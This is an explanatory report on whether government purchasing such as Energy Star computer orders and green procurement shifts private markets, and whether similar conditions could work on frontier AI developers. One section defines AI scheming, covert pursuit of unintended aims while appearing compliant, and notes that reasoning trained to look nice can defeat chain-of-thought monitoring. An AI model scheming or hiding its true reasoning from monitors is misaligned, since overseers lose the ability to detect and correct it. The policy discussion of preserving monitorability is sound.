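# Energy Star and green public procurement: can government purchasing set industry norms, and would it work on frontier AI developers?

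## What are Energy Star and green public procurement?

Energy Star is the voluntary US government label for energy-efficient products. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began it in 1992 with desktop computers, and it now covers more than 75 product categories, according to Energy Star's *Federal Procurement Policies for Energy-Saving Products*. Green public procurement is government purchasing that requires or favours products meeting environmental criteria. In April 1993, President Clinton combined the two by ordering federal agencies to buy computers that qualified for the label. He wanted to lower the government's electricity bills, and he expected its large orders to lead computer makers to adopt efficient designs for all their customers. Governments have since tried to influence the markets for paper, buildings, fuel and food in a similar way.

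Whether such a bet can succeed depends first on whom a rule binds. Labels, purchasing requirements and minimum standards are easy to confuse because they can all use the same technical test. The example of a single desktop computer shows how they differ.

### One desktop computer, three kinds of rule

Office computers of the early 1990s used most of their electricity while nobody was at the keyboard. *Energy Star Computers* (Johnson and Zoi, 1992) describes the problem as the EPA saw it when it designed the label. A desktop with its monitor drew 150 to 250 watts. Computers sat idle for about 80 percent of the time they were on, and staff left 30 to 40 percent of them running overnight and at weekends. Notebook computers already had parts that could switch to a low-power state without losing the user's work. Manufacturers told the EPA that they had not put such parts into desktops mainly because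 customers did not ask about energy use.

Energy Star is a voluntary label. To use it, a manufacturer signed a memorandum with the EPA and agreed to build desktops that dropped to 30 watts or less when idle, a cut of about 70 percent from normal power. In return, it could print the Energy Star logo on the product and in its advertisements. Firms that did not join could still sell to anyone who would buy.

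The EPA considered two other tests before it chose the sleep state. A flat cap on power would have favoured weak machines and done nothing about idle hours. A limit on energy per user would have required the agency to guess how each buyer worked. The sleep test was simple, and most manufacturers could meet it quickly, but Johnson and Zoi acknowledged that a power-hungry desktop with a sleep mode could earn the logo while an efficient one without it could not. They thought the two machines would rarely compete for the same buyer. The flaw matters beyond 1992 because a government that writes a label into its purchasing rules also adopts the flaws in the label's test.

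A purchasing requirement restricts what a government buys, not what a firm may sell to others. From October 1993, a federal agency could not buy a desktop that failed the sleep test unless the agency's head granted an exemption. The manufacturer could still legally sell that desktop to other customers, or build an efficient model for the government and a cheaper one for everyone else.

A minimum standard is a legal requirement that every product on the market must meet. The bank could not buy the failing desktop under one either, because no one could legally sell it. The United States has no federal minimum standard for desktop computers, though California has had one since 2019. Johnson and Zoi acknowledged that regulation might have worked faster and with more certainty. They still preferred a voluntary program because they thought it could encourage firms to exceed any given threshold,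 whereas a fixed standard gives them little reason to do so.

The purchasing requirement is compulsory for the government but optional for other buyers. A minimum standard, if enforced, changes what private buyers get by law, whereas a purchasing requirement can affect them only through the choices of manufacturers and other customers. Someone has to measure whether those choices changed.

Even when the government buys efficient computers for itself, much of the saving depends on how they are used. The Federal Energy Management Program (FEMP), the Department of Energy office that advises agencies on efficient buying, gives an example in *Covered Product Category* (2012). A low-efficiency desktop typical of private offices used 437 kilowatt-hours a year. An Energy Star desktop used 294 with power management off and 54 with it on. Over four years, the best case saved $124 in electricity compared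 with the worst, so FEMP judged the Energy Star desktop worth buying at a premium of up to $123. Most of the saving came from power management, which cut use by 240 kilowatt-hours a year, compared with 143 from buying the Energy Star desktop.

### The American orders and statutes

Federal purchasing was part of the plan for the label from the start. Johnson and Zoi described an interagency task force on the government's computer purchases, which they expected to raise demand for efficient machines. They also cited an official forecast that the programme and related efforts would save 26 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000. The forecast combined an engineering assumption, that an efficient machine would use 57 percent less energy, with a guess about buyers' choices, that such machines would take 65 percent of the market.

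President Clinton created federal demand for Energy Star computers on 21 April 1993 with Executive Order 12845, *Requiring Agencies to Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993). The order, a president's instruction to the agencies under him, gave them 180 days to make sure that all the personal computers, monitors and printers they acquired met the Energy Star requirements. Suppliers had to ship the equipment with the sleep feature already on, and agencies had to cover the feature in routine computer training. Agency heads could grant exemptions case by case, for reasons of availability, significant extra cost, performance or mission, and had to report them every year to the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency. The preamble describes the federal government as "the largest purchaser of computer equipment in the world" and able to "greatly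 accelerate" the move to efficient machines.

Six months later Clinton widened the idea from electricity to the whole life of a product. The White House's *Statement on Signing the Executive Order on Federal Acquisition* (1993) accompanied Executive Order 12873 of 20 October 1993. The order defined "environmentally preferable" goods and services as those that affect human health and the environment less than competing products that serve the same purpose. Agencies could consider everything from raw materials to disposal when making the comparison. Copier paper had to contain at least 20 percent postconsumer material (fibre recovered from used and discarded products) from the end of 1994, and 30 percent from the end of 1998. For five kinds of goods, including retread tyres and re-refined oil, all purchases had to meet EPA guidelines unless the agency justified an exception in writing. Clinton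 again wanted to influence the wider market, with federal demand helping to "spur private sector development of new technologies and use of such products".

In 2001, President George W. Bush issued Executive Order 13221, which the White House published as *Energy Efficient Standby Power Devices* (2001), to limit the power that appliances draw when they are plugged in but apparently off. Bush called phone chargers and similar products "vampire devices", as Government Executive reported in *Bush orders agencies to buy energy-efficient products* (2001). When agencies bought off-the-shelf products with a standby function, the order required them to choose ones that used no more than one watt in standby, or the lowest standby wattage available if none met the limit. This applied only where the choice was practical, paid for itself over the product's life and did not compromise performance. The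 Department of Energy was to list the products covered and review the list each year.

All of this rested on presidential instruction, which a later president can withdraw. Congress put the central duty into law with section 104 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, now codified in the U.S. Code's *Federal procurement of energy efficient products*. An agency that needs an energy-using product in a covered category must buy either an Energy Star product or one that FEMP has designated as among the most efficient 25 percent of its kind. The agency's head can make an exception only by finding in writing that no such product that meets the agency's needs is reasonably available, or that buying one would not be cost-effective over the product's life. The law does not cover combat equipment. GSA and the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the military, may supply only qualifying products in covered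 categories, unless the ordering agency makes one of the same written findings. This restriction is sensible because the clerk who orders a printer may not know about section 104. In December 2007 Congress added the one-watt standby rule to the same statute.

The next order covered environmental effects of computers beyond their energy use. The Electronic Product Environmental Assessment Tool (EPEAT), launched in July 2006, is a registry of electronics that meet environmental criteria, and public buyers can require that the products they purchase be on it. In Executive Order 13423, *Strengthening Federal Environmental, Energy, and Transportation Management* (2007), Bush told agencies to meet at least 95 percent of their needs for electronic products with EPEAT-registered ones, wherever an EPEAT standard existed. He also told them to enable the Energy Star feature on their computers and monitors,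 which repeated the 1993 instruction to have sleep modes switched on.

According to the federal guidance page *Product Purchasing and Computer Power Management for Federal Agencies*, every product in the EPEAT registry was by definition Energy Star qualified. EPEAT added criteria on matters such as hazardous materials and disposal, and graded the products. The contracting rule in the Federal Register, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; FAR Case 2006–030, Electronic Products Environmental Assessment Tool (EPEAT)* (2007), lists three grades: Bronze for meeting every required criterion, Silver for also meeting half of the optional criteria, and Gold for also meeting three quarters of them. The rule also shows that registration was inexpensive, with the smallest vendors paying $1,000 a year to register all their products. Manufacturers decided whether their own products met the standard.

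Executive orders bind agencies, not vendors. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing, binds vendors through standard clauses that contracting officers insert into contracts. Two of these clauses date from December 2007. Clause 52.223-15 required contractors to deliver Energy Star or FEMP-designated products, and it also covered equipment they bought for their own use while performing services at a federally controlled facility. Clause 52.223-16 required them to supply only computers with at least Bronze registration, or Silver if the agency chose a stricter version. In April 2024 the agencies that maintain the FAR merged the environmental requirements into one clause, 52.223-23. Under current guidance in the Department of Energy's *Understanding Federal Purchasing Requirements for Energy-Using Products*, the efficiency rules apply even to small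 purchases on a government payment card. The Trump administration narrowed the regulation in 2025 but kept the duties required by statute, according to GSA's *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 23* (2025).

Only some of these documents express a hope of moving private markets. Clinton stated it outright in both of his orders. Bush's standby order mentions only encouraging energy conservation by the federal government. His 2007 order describes itself as a matter of internal management, which is stock legal disclaimer language and proves little by itself, but the order's statement of policy also concerns only what agencies do. An order that only cut federal electricity bills would therefore have met Bush's stated aims but not Clinton's. Market ambitions returned with President Biden's Executive Order 14057, which was meant partly to "incentivize markets for sustainable products and services",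 as quoted in Beveridge & Diamond's *Trump Administration Moves Forward with Rollback of Sustainable Procurement Language in FAR*.

### The European approach, and how much governments buy

The European Union has relied more on common criteria that public authorities may adopt than on requirements to buy green products. In its 2008 communication *Public Procurement for a Better Environment*, the European Commission described green public procurement as a process in which authorities seek goods, services and works with a smaller environmental impact over their life cycle than alternatives with the same function. The Commission drafts two sets of criteria for each product group, a core set that most suppliers can meet and a more demanding comprehensive set, which towns and ministries can copy into their tenders. The communication proposed that half of all public tenders be green by 2010, a political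 target with no penalty for missing it. Besides reducing the public sector's own environmental impact, the Commission wanted to encourage innovation and the use of green standards in private purchasing. The EU also used the Energy Star label for office equipment until 2018 under an agreement with the United States, and a 2008 regulation required central governments to demand at least that level of efficiency in their larger contracts.

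The Commission put public purchasing at about 16 percent of the EU's gross domestic product (GDP) in 2008. More recent figures from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, put it at roughly 13 percent of GDP across its membership. These totals cover every level of government and everything from hospital supplies to motorways, so they are a poor guide to government's share of the market for any one product. US federal contracts alone amount to less than 3 percent of American GDP. The federal government could be the largest single purchaser of computers, as Clinton's order claimed, and still buy only a small fraction of all the computers sold.

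### Why the record bears on AI

Government purchasing has also been proposed as a way to make AI safety measures normal when competition pushes against them. The proposal concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their training practices might make scheming less likely or easier to catch. A training practice is a choice about how to train a model, as opposed to how the model behaves in a test or how customers may use it. Scheming is an AI system's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, while it appears to comply. Many models, for example, write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers, all else equal, avoid training that reasoning to "look nice", since monitoring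 fails if the written reasoning does not match what the system does. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that models which do not reason in human language might perform as well for less money, so a developer who keeps the reasoning readable risks losing to one who does not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) presents government purchasing as a possible middle ground between industry-wide mandates and inaction, and suggests that governments require independent audits before they buy AI services for health or defence. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, goes further, arguing that federal spending power can turn a voluntary framework for frontier models into a condition of doing business. Three decades of green purchasing can help show how far such conditions spread beyond the government's own contracts.

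## How could a government's purchases change what private buyers get?

A purchasing requirement does not bind private customers, so it can change what they get only by changing what firms offer and charge or what customers want. Government is seldom the main customer. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, cite an estimate by the economist Donald Marron that federal, state and local governments account for 26 percent of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, a larger share than for any other product except munitions. Private customers make more than three quarters of the purchases of nearly every other product.

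In *LEED Adopters*, an early draft of the same study, Simcoe and Toffel sort the possible effects by whether they work through supply or demand, and by whether they make private purchases greener or less green. They build on a framework from Marron (2004), *Greener Public Purchasing as an Environmental Policy Instrument*. They studied LEED, the US Green Building Council's certification standard for buildings, but the framework fits any product. Each type of effect should also produce a different pattern in the data, which researchers need because private purchases can rise after a purchasing order for unrelated reasons.

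### Lower costs and new suppliers

The most familiar route is through larger scale, which lowers costs. A firm that makes more of a product can spread the cost of design and tooling over more units, and its engineers find cheaper methods as they go. A government can place the early orders, paying a price that private customers would refuse. Once the cost per unit falls, the firm can charge private customers less, and their orders reduce the cost further.

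Integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one piece of silicon, are the classic example. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use them, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II missile. The analyst Slomovic, quoted in FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018), credits these two decisions with moving the chips into large-scale production. The Apollo computer alone used 200,000 of them at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*.

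Private demand for chips grew after the government's early purchases. History of Computer Communications reports that the federal government bought all $4 million worth of chips that American firms shipped in 1962. By 1968 it was buying $115 million worth, but this was only 37 percent of the total, and other customers bought the remaining $197 million worth. Scale and learning would produce this pattern, though sales figures cannot show how much of the growth would have come anyway as chip makers improved their designs. The case is also extreme, because NASA and the Air Force were practically the whole market at the start, whereas an agency that buys efficient printers is one customer among many.

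If government purchases help private buyers through economies of scale, prices for private buyers should fall after the government's orders arrive. The effect should be largest in small markets, where firms have not yet reached an efficient size. Simcoe and Toffel used this second prediction to test for economies of scale in green building.

Government orders can also bring in new suppliers. If a compliant product is expensive to develop and the market for it is small, potential suppliers may all decide to stay out. A guaranteed order can cover the development cost for one of them. That firm then competes with existing suppliers, and prices can fall even if production costs don't.

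In the mid-1990s, for example, the New York Power Authority set out to replace 20,000 refrigerators a year in the city's public housing with the most efficient ones it could get. It used the bulk order to persuade manufacturers to produce efficient models suited to apartments, according to an evaluation by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a federal research centre. Maytag, then one of the smaller manufacturers, won the order with a newly designed model. Grist's *How NYC's public housing authority plans to transform the market for clean heat* reports that this model used half as much energy as the refrigerators already in the apartments and cost less than comparable models. Other housing authorities in the region joined the bulk orders, which lowered the price further.

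So the public buyers got a product that had not existed before. The housing authorities' own savings don't show whether private landlords then bought it too. Evidence that new firms entered the market would be a rise in the number of firms selling compliant products to any buyer, compared with similar markets where the government had no such rule. If competition lowered prices, they should also fall most where one or two firms were previously the only sellers.

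### When buyers and suppliers wait for each other

Sometimes a product would be affordable and popular if it existed, but nobody takes the first step. Property developers do not want to commission green buildings in a city where no architect knows how to design them, and architects do not want to spend time learning until developers ask. Both are behaving sensibly, but the green buildings don't get built. Economists call this excess inertia.

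A city government can break the deadlock by announcing that its own new buildings will meet LEED. This gives architects a reason to take the LEED accreditation exam, which cost about $350 in 2004 and takes time to prepare for, and gives local distributors a reason to stock the right materials. When a private developer later considers a green building, the people and supplies are already in town. Without them, the first developer would have had to find or train a whole chain of specialists, so the exam fee understates the expense that developer would have faced, as Simcoe and Toffel point out.

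A government can help by naming one standard. The US Department of Agriculture created its organic certification partly because farmers and shoppers faced a confusing number of private organic labels and could not settle on one. But the government may choose badly, and architects and suppliers who have invested in its choice will be reluctant to switch. Simcoe and Toffel acknowledge this danger for LEED, whose main rival was Energy Star's label for buildings. They could not tell whether the cities had locked builders into LEED or had joined the standard that was already winning.

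If the deadlock explanation is right, more accredited architects should lead to more private green buildings, and vice versa. If only one of these effects existed, there would be no deadlock for the government to break. Finding both does not prove there was one, since the two sides of a market can encourage each other without ever having been stuck. A government's commitment should also matter most while a standard is new, and little once every local architect is accredited.

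### Labels and examples

A customer cannot see how a building will perform or how much electricity a printer will use overnight. Labels are meant to provide this information, but they work only if customers know about them and believe them. When a government writes a label into its purchasing rules, more people hear of it, and they may reasonably assume that someone has checked that it is reliable. Customers who already wanted an efficient product can then find one. This should work best for a little-known label on a product that benefits the buyer directly, such as by lowering their electricity bill.

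A survey of recognition and trust before and after the rule would be the most direct evidence. Simcoe and Toffel used a less direct test. If publicity releases existing demand, the response should be strongest where people care most about the environment. Simcoe and Toffel measured that concern partly by votes on environmental ballot measures and ownership of the Toyota Prius, a hybrid car.

The government's example can also change how much customers care about the label. A firm or household that already knew about the label but had ignored it might follow the government because it feels that responsible buyers now do so. Economists call this moral suasion, and it is most plausible among people who already sympathise with the policy.

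In 2006, the Swedish government set a goal that 25 percent of publicly purchased food should be organic by the end of 2010, hoping for several of these effects at once. According to Jörgensen (2021), in *Stimulating green production through the public procurement of final products*, the government reasoned that public demand would create economies of scale in processing and marketing, which would lower prices and widen the range in the shops. Public demand would also set an example for households. Swedish authorities were paying for organic food advertising aimed at households at the same time, so they could not tell from a rise in grocery sales alone whether or how the public purchases had contributed.

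Moral suasion is probably the hardest route to demonstrate. A researcher would need to find private purchases rising while price, availability and knowledge of the label stayed the same. An experiment could come closer to isolating the effect by telling some customers about the government's policy, telling others only about the label, and comparing what they bought.

### How government buying can backfire

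All of this assumes that private buyers respond in the direction the government wants, but they may do the opposite. Marron (1997) showed in *Buying Green* that the result depends on how the cost of production changes as output grows.

Government purchases can crowd out private ones. If producers can expand the supply of a green product only at a rising cost per unit, the government's orders push up its price, and some private customers switch to the ordinary version. The government has also stopped buying the ordinary version, so its price may fall, leading more private customers to switch. If the supply of the green product cannot expand at all, private purchases fall by as much as government purchases rise. For example, a utility with 100 megawatt-hours of wind power that sells 20 to a ministry has 20 fewer to sell to households, so air pollution does not fall.

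With large economies of scale, Marron's argument reverses, and private purchases reinforce the government's. The same product can plausibly show both effects at different times. A factory running at full capacity may ration its customers this year and open a cheaper production line next year, so a researcher who measures too early could find crowding out and miss the later spillover.

Simcoe and Toffel note that crowding out should be worse when customers regard the ordinary product as a close substitute, but they could find no clear example of it in green purchasing. The closest evidence came from green electricity in the United States, where supply appeared to respond little to price and sellers spent subsidies mainly on marketing rather than new generating plants.

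A newer study, *The greener, the better?* (Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida, 2024), used data from 2007 to 2019 to compare the results of publicly traded American firms before and after they first won a contract under a federal programme for products made with recycled materials. It found no sign that the government's green purchases had displaced private sales, and the winners' revenue from other customers rose. Their spending on research and development also rose, which the researchers think explains much of the improvement in their performance. This is evidence against crowding out at the winning firms, but it does not settle whether crowding out occurred across the market, because revenue from private customers includes sales of ordinary products and some of it may have come at the expense of rivals who did not win contracts.

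Marron also showed that a green purchasing policy can increase environmental damage even when it raises the green product's market share. As a hypothetical example, suppose an ordinary unit does 10 points of damage and a green one does 6. A market that sells 80 ordinary and 20 green units does 920 points of damage. If the policy makes green units cheap enough to attract new customers, the market might sell 70 ordinary and 40 green units. The green share would rise from 20 to 36 percent, but the damage would also rise, to 940 points. Findings by Chiappinelli and colleagues suggest this risk deserves attention. After firms won green contracts, their emissions fell by about 5 percent relative to their assets, but the researchers could detect no fall in total emissions, possibly because the firms had grown.

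A pass-or-fail rule can also discourage manufacturers from exceeding the standard, because a product that barely passes earns the same government business as one that passes easily. A manufacturer that would have built a computer with a 20-watt sleep mode may use cheaper parts and stop at 30 watts if that is the limit. Customers could then buy more certified products even as the best ones disappear from the shops. Simcoe and Toffel consider this especially likely when firms have written the standard themselves to head off stricter regulation. A cluster of products just inside the limit that was not there before the rule would suggest that this is happening.

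A government can reduce the problem by rewarding improvement beyond the minimum. The recycled-materials programme, as Chiappinelli and colleagues describe it, tells agencies to choose the product with the highest practicable recycled content, so a supplier can still gain by doing better than its rivals.

Finally, private buyers may become complacent if they think the government is already doing enough. A company considering wind power might read that a ministry has bought some and conclude that the problem is being dealt with. Private sales would then fall, as they would with crowding out. Prices help to tell the two apart, since crowding out requires the green product to become more expensive or harder to get, while complacency can reduce private purchases at an unchanged price.

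### The seller's choice

The supply effects begin only if some firm decides to make the compliant product. In a theoretical analysis, *Is Environmental Policy by Public Procurement Effective?*, Lundberg, Marklund and Strömbäck (2016) concluded that green purchasing has limited potential as environmental policy, and can be counterproductive, because its effect depends on whether polluting firms choose to adapt. They also argued that governments should set a standard beyond those firms' existing technology. That is reasonable, since a standard that every firm already meets changes nothing, but a harder standard also gives firms more reason not to adapt.

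A seller facing a new purchasing requirement can make every unit compliant, make a separate compliant version for the government only, or give up the government's business. The calculation below is this report's own and uses invented figures.

Let N be the number of units the firm sells, g the government's share of them, and m the profit on each. Developing the compliant design costs K once, and each compliant unit costs an extra c to make. Keeping a separate government version costs S, for things like extra inventory and testing. Assume for now that private customers will pay nothing extra for the feature and that prices stay the same. Then:

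- Complying everywhere costs K + cN.
- A split product line costs K + cgN + S.
- Declining government business costs mgN in lost profit.

A firm might sell 1,000,000 units, 5 percent of them to the government, at a profit of $50 each. If development costs $0.5 million and a separate version costs $1 million, whether the government's purchases change what private buyers get depends on the extra cost per unit.

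| Extra cost per unit (c) | Comply everywhere | Split product line | Decline government business | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $1.0 million | $1.525 million | $2.5 million | Comply everywhere |
| $10 | $10.5 million | $2.0 million | $2.5 million | Split product line |
| $30 | $30.5 million | $3.0 million | $2.5 million | Decline |

Private customers get the feature only in the first row. The firm switches from one product to two when c passes about $1.05, and it stops selling to the government when c passes $20. Between those two values, the government gets exactly what it ordered, but nobody else's purchases change.

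A bigger government share would make the firm much more willing to serve the government but barely more willing to give everyone the same product. If the government bought 20 percent of the units instead of 5, the firm would keep the government's business until c reached $42.50, but it would still split the line once c passed $1.25. If the share is very small, the policy can fail completely. At 1 percent, the government's business is worth $0.5 million to the firm, which is no more than the development cost, so the firm would decline at any positive c.

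Making it harder for a firm to produce a separate version for the government helps less than it seems to, because the firm can stop selling to the government. If a separate version cost $20 million instead of $1 million, the firm with a $10 extra cost would give up the government's business, which would cost it $2.5 million, rather than spend $10.5 million to comply everywhere. It would comply everywhere only if the extra cost were below $2.

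Costs can also fall over time. A firm might start by making a separate government version for $10 a unit, learn to make it for $1, and then find it cheaper to sell that one version to everyone. So selling a separate version at first doesn't always mean the purchasing policy has failed, though it does if costs stay high.

Low-standby electronics seem to fit the first row. In *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power*, Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues estimated that reducing the power a device draws when it is off would typically cost the manufacturer between nothing and $1. They found no systematic difference in shop prices between devices with low and high standby power. At that cost, manufacturers would have little reason to make a separate model for the government.

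Now suppose private customers will pay an extra v per unit for the feature. A firm that complies everywhere collects v on every private sale, so that option now costs K + cN − v(1 − g)N. The other two options cost the same as before. If the feature adds $10 to the cost of each unit and customers will pay $10 more for it, complying everywhere costs $1 million, compared with $2 million for a split line, so the firm that was going to build two versions now builds one.

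In this example, the requirement leads the firm to comply everywhere when v is between about $8.95 and $11.05. Below that range, the firm includes the feature only in what it sells to the government. Above it, the feature pays for itself, so the firm has reason to add it without a government order. This makes spillover hard to measure, because the products most likely to spread after a purchasing order include some that would have spread anyway. A researcher needs a comparison with similar products or places that the order did not affect.

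Here v is the amount customers will actually pay for the feature, which may be much less than it is worth to them. Harris and colleagues estimated that low standby power would save about $10 in electricity over a device's life, roughly ten times the highest typical cost of providing it. But computer makers told the EPA that their customers never asked about energy use. If customers never ask, v is close to zero however large the saving, and only the government's orders can persuade the firm to provide the feature. A credible label can raise v by showing customers a saving they would otherwise miss.

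## Did federal purchasing orders change the computers and electronics sold to everyone?

In 1993, adding a sleep mode to desktop computers was cheap, but private customers were not asking for one. Energy Star's *Product Retrospective* (2012) relays one major manufacturer's account that it had considered adding low-power states to its main product line until its marketing department said it wasn't worth doing. A modest incentive, such as an order from a large customer, could be enough to change such a company's mind.

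By about 2001, almost every computer, monitor and printer sold in the United States had the feature. Researchers who studied the program gave President Clinton's 1993 order much of the credit. They may be right, but the order came at nearly the same time as the label, the necessary chips and the first products, so its effect is hard to isolate. The evidence is thinner for President Bush's 2001 order on standby power, where the best-known estimate of its effect is a forecast.

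### Computers before and after the 1993 order

Clinton's order of 21 April 1993 gave agencies until 18 October to comply. Under the text published by the White House, agencies also had to add the sleep feature to existing contracts wherever the contractor agreed and the likely energy savings covered any extra cost. A manufacturer with a federal contract therefore had a reason to change its models that year instead of waiting for the next round of bidding.

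Federal agencies bought half a million microcomputers a year and accounted for 5 to 10 percent of all computers bought in the country, according to *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market*, a technical report from the Electric Power Research Institute. The Department of Defense bought half of the federal total, and the ten largest agencies bought 80 to 90 percent, so a manufacturer could reach most of the federal market through a few agencies.

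A rough check supports the estimate. *Asleep on the job*, an article from the program's early days, put the number of personal computers in the United States at 30 to 35 million. Johnson and Zoi, in *Energy Star Computers*, reported that owners replaced them every four to six years. Replacements alone would come to 5 to 9 million machines a year, and the government's half a million would be about 6 to 10 percent of that. Counting sales to first-time buyers would make the government's share smaller.

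Harris and colleagues, writing about ten years later, report that manufacturers paid little attention to the label until Clinton signed the order, and that participation then rose "almost overnight". They say firms rushed to join because they wanted to keep their federal sales and avoid falling behind with other customers, whom they expected to follow the government. Most of these writers worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre that had studied office equipment since the 1980s, and two worked at FEMP. They knew the program well, but they also had an interest in its success, and they gave no membership figures for the claim.

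Reports from the time support only part of this account. Eight manufacturers signed agreements on 17 June 1992, ten months before the order. The EPA (1992) named them as Apple, Compaq, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, NCR, Smith Corona and Zenith Data Systems, and said they accounted for 35 percent of the American market for personal computers and workstations. So several of the biggest firms were interested from the start.

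Many more firms joined the program after the order. In the weeks after it, the Los Angeles Times' *ALR Joining Makers of Energy-Wise Computers* reported that about 20 manufacturers had already announced plans for qualifying machines. The program had 100 companies by September, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), and nearly 300 about a year after the order, according to E Magazine's *The Coming of Green Computers*.

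These counts exaggerate the change in the market. The 300 included makers of software and accessories, and only about 75 of them had products on sale. The count also gives a small firm that joined in 1994 the same weight as IBM, which joined in 1992. The members' share of sales is a better guide. EPA's *Purchasing An Energy Star Computer* (1994) reports that members sold more than 75 percent of American desktops by July 1994, compared with 35 percent for the original eight. The later members were therefore important too, though the figure includes computers that did not qualify for the label.

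The number of qualifying products rose even faster, from none to more than 2,000 by July 1994, counting monitors and printers as well as computers. The first of them reached the market in June 1993, according to a later technical report also titled *Energy Star Computers*. The label came into use that same month, so the count started from zero and would have risen quickly whether or not the government ordered anything.

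Some of the early products must also have been in development before Clinton signed the order. The Los Angeles Times' *TECHNOLOGY* (1993) reported that IBM would show its first "green" desktop on 15 June, eight weeks after the order. IBM had joined the program a year earlier, and it probably did not design a new computer in eight weeks. The order could still have persuaded IBM to put the feature into more of its later models.

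### Why the feature spread so easily

Manufacturers already had the technology they needed and mainly had to move it from laptops into desktops. TidBITS's *The Apple Environment* complained at the time that Apple's desktop Macs did not sleep, although its PowerBook laptops already did so to save their batteries.

Chip companies did much of this work. In July 1993, Microprocessor Report's *Energy Star PCs Debut* described new chip sets, the supporting chips that connect a computer's processor to its other parts. These chip sets combined the power management of notebooks with the performance that desktop buyers expected. Seven companies had announced them, and most expected to ship that autumn, in time for computers announced at the industry's big trade show. The magazine credited the Energy Star program with prompting the new chip sets.

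This probably helps explain why the feature reached private customers. A computer maker that bought one of these chip sets got power management with it, and had little to gain from leaving it out of the machines it sold to banks and households. None of these accounts mentions a manufacturer that built desktops with a sleep mode only for the government. The seller's-choice calculation would predict the same thing at a cost this low.

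The evidence on cost is fairly good, though some of it comes from people promoting the program. The EPA told buyers in 1994 that Energy Star computers cost no more than others. In *Efficiency Improvements In U.S. Office Equipment*, Koomey, Piette and colleagues cited trade-article figures showing no difference in cost between colour monitors with and without power management. For other equipment, they relied partly on the argument that firms in a highly competitive industry would not adopt a voluntary label if doing so raised their prices. That argument is weaker once a purchasing order exists, because a firm that wanted federal business could no longer freely ignore the label and might have accepted a small extra cost to keep an important customer.

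The low cost also makes it easier to believe that manufacturers would have added sleep modes without an order. The eight original members had agreed to add them before any order existed. But the technology had been available in laptops for some time, and the marketing department in Energy Star's story had seen no reason to use it in desktops. The label alone might have changed this, but the order gave firms a deadline and a specific customer.

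### How much credit does the order deserve?

The feature eventually spread far beyond the government's own purchases. Webber, Brown and colleagues (2002) estimated in *Savings Estimates for the ENERGY STAR® Voluntary Labeling Program*, a status report for 2001, that 90 percent of computers, 95 percent of monitors and almost all printers sold in the United States met the label's requirements. Even if every federal purchase qualified, private customers and other governments must have bought most of the qualifying machines.

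This was also faster than officials had expected in 1992, when their forecast assumed that efficient machines would take 65 percent of the market by 2000. The gap of about 25 points does not measure the order's effect, because the forecast may have been wrong and a federal task force was already working on computer purchases when Johnson and Zoi cited it.

Webber and colleagues wrote that Energy Star products came to dominate the market "largely due to" the order, because the size of the federal market pushed manufacturers to take part, but they gave no calculation to support this. Their savings estimates exclude products that they thought would have met the requirements without the program. However, the estimates still combine the effects of the label and its promotion with any effect of federal purchasing. They acknowledged that purchasing programs and utility rebates also used the label,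 and that they had not tried to separate the savings.

Koomey and colleagues made the clearest estimate of what would have happened without Energy Star and the related federal purchasing policies. They modelled office equipment in American commercial buildings, using industry sales forecasts, surveys of how people used their machines and power measurements. They compared a scenario with neither policy to the outcome they considered most likely under the program, and found a saving of 11 billion kilowatt-hours in 2000, worth about $900 million a year. Less favourable assumptions reduced the saving to 6 billion, and the most favourable raised it to 16 billion.

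Their model cannot isolate the effect of the purchasing order, because the comparison removes both the label and the order. It was also a forecast, made when the program was only a few years old. Koomey said in Berkeley Lab's *Study Finds ENERGY STAR Office Equipment Could Save $1 Billion per Year* (1996) that nobody had comprehensively analyzed the program's possible savings before. The results vary mostly with how many users would leave the sleep mode on, which affects how much electricity the feature saves but not whether private customers received it.

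The EPA introduced labels for fax machines in 1994 and copiers in 1995, but Clinton's order named neither. If the order had a large effect of its own, qualifying computers should have gained market share faster in the years after their label appeared than qualifying copiers did after theirs. This comparison would be imperfect, because copiers use different technology and their makers might have expected a federal rule to follow. It would still be better evidence of the order's effect than a rising total, but neither Koomey's nor Webber's study includes it.

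Events abroad also make it harder to credit the later figures to federal purchasing. Koomey and colleagues noted that many European countries and Japan were likely to adopt the Energy Star requirements for office equipment. A company that sold the same computers worldwide would then have had another reason to include the feature, even if the American government had lost interest.

On this evidence, the order probably sped up a change that was already under way and brought in firms that would otherwise have waited. How much time it saved is unknown, and the data fall well short of showing that it transformed the market by itself.

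### The one-watt order

In the early 2000s, a device typically drew 3 to 5 watts of standby power, the power it uses when it appears to be off. Homes had so many devices that standby power made up as much as 10 percent of household electricity use, according to Harris and colleagues. One estimate put standby use in American homes and commercial buildings at 75,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 75 billion kilowatt-hours, a year.

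Alan Meier, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and one of Harris's co-authors, proposed the one-watt target for all kinds of devices in 1997. He had found that a newer type of power supply could bring many of them below one watt at little or no cost. He suggested a deadline of 2010 so that manufacturers could make the change when they next redesigned their products.

Bush's order came much sooner. A power-supply manufacturer with close ties to the administration showed him an exhibit, built by the laboratory, of how much standby power familiar products used, and Bush asked his staff for a voluntary program. Bills to impose mandatory limits were before both houses of Congress that year, so manufacturers who cooperated may have been trying to avoid regulation as well as to keep federal sales.

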